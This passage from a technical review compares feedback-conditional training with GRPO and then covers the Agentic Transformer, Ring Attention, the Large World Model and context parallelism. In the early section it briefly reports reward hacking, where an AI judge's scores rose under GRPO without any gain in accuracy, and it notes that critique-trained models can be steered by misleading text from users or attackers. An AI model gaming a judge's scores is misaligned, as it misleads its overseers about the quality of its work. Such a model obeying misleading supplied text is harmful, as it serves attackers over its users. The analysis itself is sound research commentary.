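The feedback-conditional policy method trains a model to produce an answer given the question and a comment on that answer. In use, a favourable comment goes before the question. Each sequence contains only one answer, so the method is closer to conditional SFT than to CoH, but it uses a specific comment instead of a fixed label. The comments came from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rather than from people. After training on a fixed set of answers, the model generates new answers conditioned on favourable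 comments, gets fresh comments on them and trains again.

They compared this with two methods that use scores. Rejection sampling fine-tunes only on correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, scores several answers to the same question and favours those that beat the group's average. All runs started from a seven-billion-parameter base model in Alibaba's Qwen family. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

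| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, fixed answers | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, with fresh answers | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The feedback-conditional policy matched the best score-based results when it was trained on newly generated answers. Its leads of 0.3 points are too small to count as wins. When it was trained on a fixed set of answers, the setting closest to CoH's, it did worse than a model trained only on the correct ones.

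In the three-answer example, a second round of conditioning raises the probability of answer C from 0.25 to 0.45, and a third raises it to 0.63. Each round shifts probability further in the same direction, so repeated conditioning achieves much of the effect of reward maximisation. Liu and colleagues tested only the equivalent of one round.

Luo and colleagues overstate their case when they say their method needs no verifiers, scores or data filtering. For the first stage, they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, then took one of each per question. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to choose the favourable comments.

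They also have more interesting evidence that the method resists reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without doing better work. GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores later in training, but the answers were no more accurate on the maths tests. Comments could still cause problems. When favourable comments praised brevity, the model's answers grew shorter and shorter, and training became unstable until the researchers removed those comments.

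The comments also strongly affected the trained model's answers. On one maths test it scored 68.5 per cent with a favourable comment in front of the question and 17.1 per cent with a harsh one. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models which learn from critiques may follow them indiscriminately, even when the critiques are wrong. The maths result doesn't test that directly, because the harsh comment works as a request for a bad answer rather than as a mistaken correction. But it shows how strongly the text can influence the model, and a user or an attacker could supply misleading text. Tayal and colleagues add that no formal theory yet establishes when written feedback makes learning more efficient.

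Numerical rewards are still "the prevailing standard" in reinforcement learning for both alignment and reasoning, according to Luo and colleagues. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward can come from that check. For more open-ended work, AI judges now supply many of the preferences that people once did. Tayal and colleagues think the loss of detail is increasingly worth accepting because these judgements are so easy to produce in bulk.

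## Learning from longer histories: the Agentic Transformer, Ring Attention and the Large World Model

Chain of Hindsight puts several answers into one training sequence, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that long chains require more computation to train on. Two short summaries add only a modest amount, but the extra computation becomes a serious obstacle when each item in the chain records a thousand steps of a robot's behaviour, as in Liu's next use of the idea.

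### Trial and error in one sequence

Liu and Abbeel (2023) applied Chain of Hindsight to agents in *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience*. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return, learns from one trajectory at a time. Their Agentic Transformer learns from up to four at a time, arranged to look like a series of improving attempts at the same goal. The feedback comes from the task's rewards rather than from human raters.

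Suppose the training program draws three recorded runs with returns of 5, 9 and 2. It sorts them from worst to best and gives all three a target of 9, the best return. As in the Decision Transformer, it subtracts each reward from the target as the run proceeds, so the first run ends with 7 remaining, the second with 4 and the third with 0. A completion marker at the end of each run is 1 if the run reached the target and 0 if it didn't. The runs may come from unrelated agents, but in sequence they resemble one agent that misses the target twice and then reaches it.

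The model learns to predict the actions in the last run, given everything before them. In use, someone requests a return and the agent tries to achieve it. If it falls short, it tries again with the earlier attempts still in its context. The weights don't change between attempts, so any improvement must come from that context.

Liu and Abbeel tested the agent on two collections of recorded data from simulated robots. D4RL, where a score of 100 matches an expert, contains many good runs. ExoRL contains mostly poor runs because eight exploration methods, including Liu's APT and APS, gathered its data without being given a task. They compared the agent mainly with TD3, which estimates the value of each action, and TD3+BC, which also keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

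| Method | D4RL average | ExoRL average |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best tenth of runs | 80.65 | 36.11 |
| Decision Transformer | 77.49 | 45.51 |
| TD3+BC | 84.83 | 100.61 |
| TD3 | 70.30 | 585.19 |
| Agentic Transformer | 85.21 | 83.02 |

The Agentic Transformer clearly beat the Decision Transformer on both D4RL and ExoRL. Its lead over TD3+BC on D4RL is too small to mean much. On ExoRL, TD3 scored seven times as high as the Agentic Transformer on average and higher on all six tasks, by factors of 2.5 to 14. Liu and Abbeel call their ExoRL results competitive with value-based methods and the best on a majority of tasks, which is true only if TD3 is excluded. They had hoped the chain would teach the model to combine the useful parts of several poor runs, but value-based methods still seem to do that far better.

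The Agentic Transformer's scores are also the best of four attempts, which raises the score of any agent whose results vary. With one attempt, it scored 81.48 on D4RL, below TD3+BC, and 58.35 on ExoRL. Picking the best attempt probably explains only a small part of the rise to 83.02 on ExoRL. When Liu and Abbeel removed the completion marker, the ExoRL score rose only from 57.09 with one attempt to 61.20 with four, so the full model appears to use its earlier attempts.

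Other variations show that the score depends heavily on how the chain is built. A model trained on single runs scored 46.45 on ExoRL, hardly better than the Decision Transformer. Shuffling the runs cut the score to 17.25, worse than plain imitation. Training on the actions in every run, instead of only the last, lowered the full model's score to 73.88. The paper on CoH for language doesn't make clear which answers count toward the loss, and this last result favours counting only the final one, at least for agents.

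*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) had already described a similar agent. It needed recordings of a reinforcement learning algorithm gradually improving at a task, whereas Liu and Abbeel could create the appearance of improvement by sorting runs from any source. *XLand-100B* (2024), which introduced a large dataset for this kind of learning, also treats rising returns within the context as essential. *In-Context Decision Transformer* (2024) took baseline figures from Liu and Abbeel's paper and beat its baselines on most D4RL tasks.

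The Algorithm Distillation paper lists the need for models that handle longer sequences as its main limitation. Liu and Abbeel had the same problem. Each step in their chain takes five tokens (target, state, action, reward and completion marker), so four runs of 1,000 steps come to 20,000 tokens.

### Exact attention, one block at a time

A transformer layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every key, converts the resulting scores into weights, and uses them to average the values. For one query q, leaving out a scaling factor, the output is:

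output = Σ exp(q · kⱼ) · vⱼ / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

The simplest program stores all the scores before averaging. A sequence of s tokens has s² scores, so a million tokens produce a trillion. At two bytes each, they take up 2,000 gigabytes for a single attention head, and each layer typically has dozens of heads working in parallel. An A100, a standard AI chip in 2023, had at most 80 gigabytes of memory.

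The formula needs only two running totals, however. A program can take the keys and values one block at a time, add each block's contribution to the top and bottom sums, discard the block's scores, and divide at the end. It also tracks the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from overflowing. The answer is the same, but memory grows with s instead of s². FlashAttention and other programs already did this.

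In *Blockwise Parallel Transformer for Large Context Models*, Liu and Abbeel (2023) reduced the memory used by the feedforward network, which processes each token after attention. The network's middle layer is several times wider than its input, and once attention needed less memory, these wide intermediate results took the most. Because the feedforward network treats every token separately, it can process a block as soon as that block's attention is finished. By their analysis, this cuts the peak memory for a layer's intermediate results to a quarter of what FlashAttention needs. On eight A100s, a model with 30 billion parameters could train on 65,000 tokens at once, compared with 16,000 using the earlier memory-saving method and 8,000 using ordinary attention. In a test on a smaller model, all three methods reached the same loss at every length they could all handle, as expected of an exact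 method.

### Passing keys and values around a ring

One device still had to store every layer's output for the whole sequence. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) removed that limit by splitting the sequence across devices. Each device keeps the queries for its own block of tokens. It starts with the keys and values for the same block, and while computing with them, it sends them to the next device and receives a new set from the previous one. With N devices, each device has compared its queries with every key after N rounds. Each device receives the blocks in a different order, but the order doesn't affect the sums.

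The transfer costs no extra time if it finishes before the computation does. Let each device hold c tokens, let d be the length of each query, key and value, let F be the device's speed in operations per second and let B be the link's speed in bytes per second. Computing the scores for one pair of blocks takes 2dc² operations, and weighting the values takes another 2dc². The keys and values come to 4cd bytes, at two bytes a number. The condition is therefore:

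4dc² / F ≥ 4cd / B, which simplifies to c ≥ F / B

Bigger blocks help because the computation grows with c² and the transfer only with c. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, and its NVLink connection carries 300 billion bytes per second, so each device needs a block of at least 1,040 tokens. Over InfiniBand, a slower link between machines that carries 12.5 billion bytes per second, the minimum rises to about 25,000. Liu and colleagues give a stricter figure of 6,200 tokens per device for NVLink. The timing condition alone doesn't require this, but they multiply the block size by six, apparently because a device has to store six blocks at once: its queries, its output, the current keys and values, and the incoming keys and values.

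The maximum sequence length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of devices. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 on eight A100s, and from 16,000 to about 8 million on the largest system of Google's TPU chips. The longest sequence in the paper's table is about 16 million tokens, for a smaller model, although the paper claims sequences of more than 100 million.

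"Near-infinite" applies to memory, not to computation. For one sequence, each layer of a model of width h needs about this many operations:

24sh² + 4s²h

The first term covers work on individual tokens, and the second covers attention, which still grows with the square of the sequence length. With h at 4,096, as in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, going from about 4,000 tokens to a million makes a sequence 256 times as long and requires about 9,600 times as much computation. Training on the same total amount of text takes about 37 times as much computation. Adding devices doesn't remove this extra work. If the number of devices and the sequence length both grow eightfold, each device has eight times as much attention to compute.

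### More attempts for the agent

Both papers used the extra room to give the Agentic Transformer longer histories. These are its average scores on the six ExoRL tasks:

| Runs in the chain | Memory method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Original | 83.02 |
| 32 | Blockwise Parallel Transformer | 111.13 |
| 128 | Ring Attention | 113.66 |

Going from 4 runs to 32 raised the score by 34 per cent. Going from 32 runs to 128, or about half a million tokens, added only 2 per cent, though the score rose on every task. The first gain may not be due to the longer history alone, because the later experiments seem to have used a network of about 350 million parameters, while the default network in the original paper had four small layers. Liu and Abbeel had already found that bigger networks did better. Even with 128 runs, the agent scored far below TD3's 585.19. On this evidence, a few dozen past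 attempts may be useful, but there is little reason to use hundreds.

Liu and colleagues list "learning from extended feedback and trial-and-errors" among the future uses of Ring Attention. Their language experiment tested a narrower ability, finding a number in a long document. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on shared ChatGPT conversations, with a context of 512,000 tokens. The model stayed accurate at lengths that the comparison chatbots could not process.

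### A model with a million tokens of context

The Large World Model (LWM) is the fullest demonstration of Ring Attention from Liu's own group. Liu and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on books, extending the context in stages from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and a million. Training on short contexts first saves computation because the model can learn connections between nearby tokens before distant ones. At each stage, they also adjusted the numbers that encode a token's position.

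They then added images and video. A separate network converts each image or video frame into 256 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and these tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence. At one frame per second, an hour of video takes about 920,000 tokens. The model can produce images and video as well as text, because it predicts both kinds of token.

LWM learns by next-token prediction, not from human feedback. The team trained its chat versions further on example conversations, without preference pairs, ratings or a reward model. To make long examples, the team had a short-context model write a question and answer about each 1,000-token piece of a book, then joined the pieces and put the questions at the end. LWM shows that a model can train on very long sequences, but it doesn't test whether long chains of feedback improve a model's behaviour.

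The Large World Model (LWM) got its best results on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model must retrieve facts hidden in a long text and is scored by the share it gets right. LWM was almost perfect at retrieving one fact from texts of up to a million tokens, but less reliable with several.

| Facts hidden | Facts requested | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
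| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

LWM also did well on long videos for its size. It scored 60.8 on questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, against 45.4 for another 7-billion-parameter model and 67.4 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was much weaker on single images, scoring 55.8 on a standard question-answering test, against 78.5 for LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the image tokens, which lose detail, especially in pictures of text. They also report that the longer context did no harm on short tasks, which is mostly right, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.39 for Llama 2 to 0.35 for the million-token version.

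An independent test, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to LWM. It ran 17 models through 13 tasks, which included following chains of variables, finding the most common words in a list and answering questions among irrelevant documents. LWM's average fell from 82.3 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 65.0 at 128,000. The team counted a context length as effective if the model scored at least 85.6, Llama 2's result at 4,000 tokens. By that measure, LWM's effective length was below 4,000.

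That verdict is a little harsh, because LWM fell below the threshold even on inputs short enough that length wasn't the problem. Its scores also fell less than those of many rivals as inputs grew longer. A Mistral model that started at 93.6 had dropped to 13.8 by 128,000 tokens. But Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4 at that length, so long inputs didn't make LWM's difficulties unavoidable. Hsieh and colleagues found that training on longer sequences generally helped, but at 256,000 tokens the LWM trained to a million tokens did worse than the version trained to 512,000. These results, for models from 2024, show that finding one fact in a long input was poor evidence of wider understanding.

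### Balancing the ring, and its use today

Language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. That makes about half the query-key comparisons unnecessary, but the original Ring Attention couldn't save time by skipping them. The device with the start of the text has almost nothing to do after the first round, since every other block comes later. The device with the end of the text is busy in every round, and the others have to wait for it.

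Brandon, Nrusimha and colleagues (2023), in *Striped Attention*, fixed this by assigning tokens to devices in rotation. With four devices, the first gets tokens 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the second gets 1, 5, 9 and so on. Every device then has both early and late tokens and can skip about half of its work in every round. The output is unchanged. Training ran up to 1.45 times faster on eight A100s and up to 1.65 times faster on 16 TPU chips, against a theoretical limit of 2.

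Engineers now use the term "context parallelism" for this way of splitting a sequence. *MCF* (2026), which describes a system for running models on long inputs, treats Ring Attention and DeepSpeed-Ulysses as the two representative methods. Ulysses rearranges the data so that each device handles the whole sequence for a few attention heads. This avoids the ring's many rounds of communication, but the number of heads limits how far Ulysses can divide the work. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) cites Qwen3-235B, which has only four heads for keys and values, as an example.

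The best method can vary between layers of a single model. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with 314 billion parameters, trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. In some layers each token draws only on a window of nearby tokens, while other layers use full attention. The developers found no single method that was efficient for both kinds of layer at that length, so they compared the options, including Ring Attention, and chose a method for each layer.

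Some later systems don't use the ring. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, reports that waiting for blocks to go all the way round became a severe bottleneck as the team added devices. It replaced the ring with operations that exchange the data in one step and give identical results. *G-Core* (2025), which describes a system for RLHF, reports that most context parallelism used ring attention at the time. G-Core instead collects all the keys and values on each device, a few heads at a time, because this handles complicated attention patterns more easily. Newer methods also need less memory. *Untied Ulysses* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of 5 million tokens, a quarter longer than earlier methods allowed, with eight H100 chips.

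Much of the current demand comes from reinforcement learning, which CoH was meant to avoid. Models trained to reason can write very long answers, and training has to process each one in full. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a balanced form of ring attention to train a small helper model that speeds up the main model's generation. Going from one chip to eight cut the time for the attention step from 17.7 seconds to 2.35, and the memory per chip from 53.2 gigabytes to 7.5. But a model still has to generate its answer one token at a time, however many devices share the context, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes.
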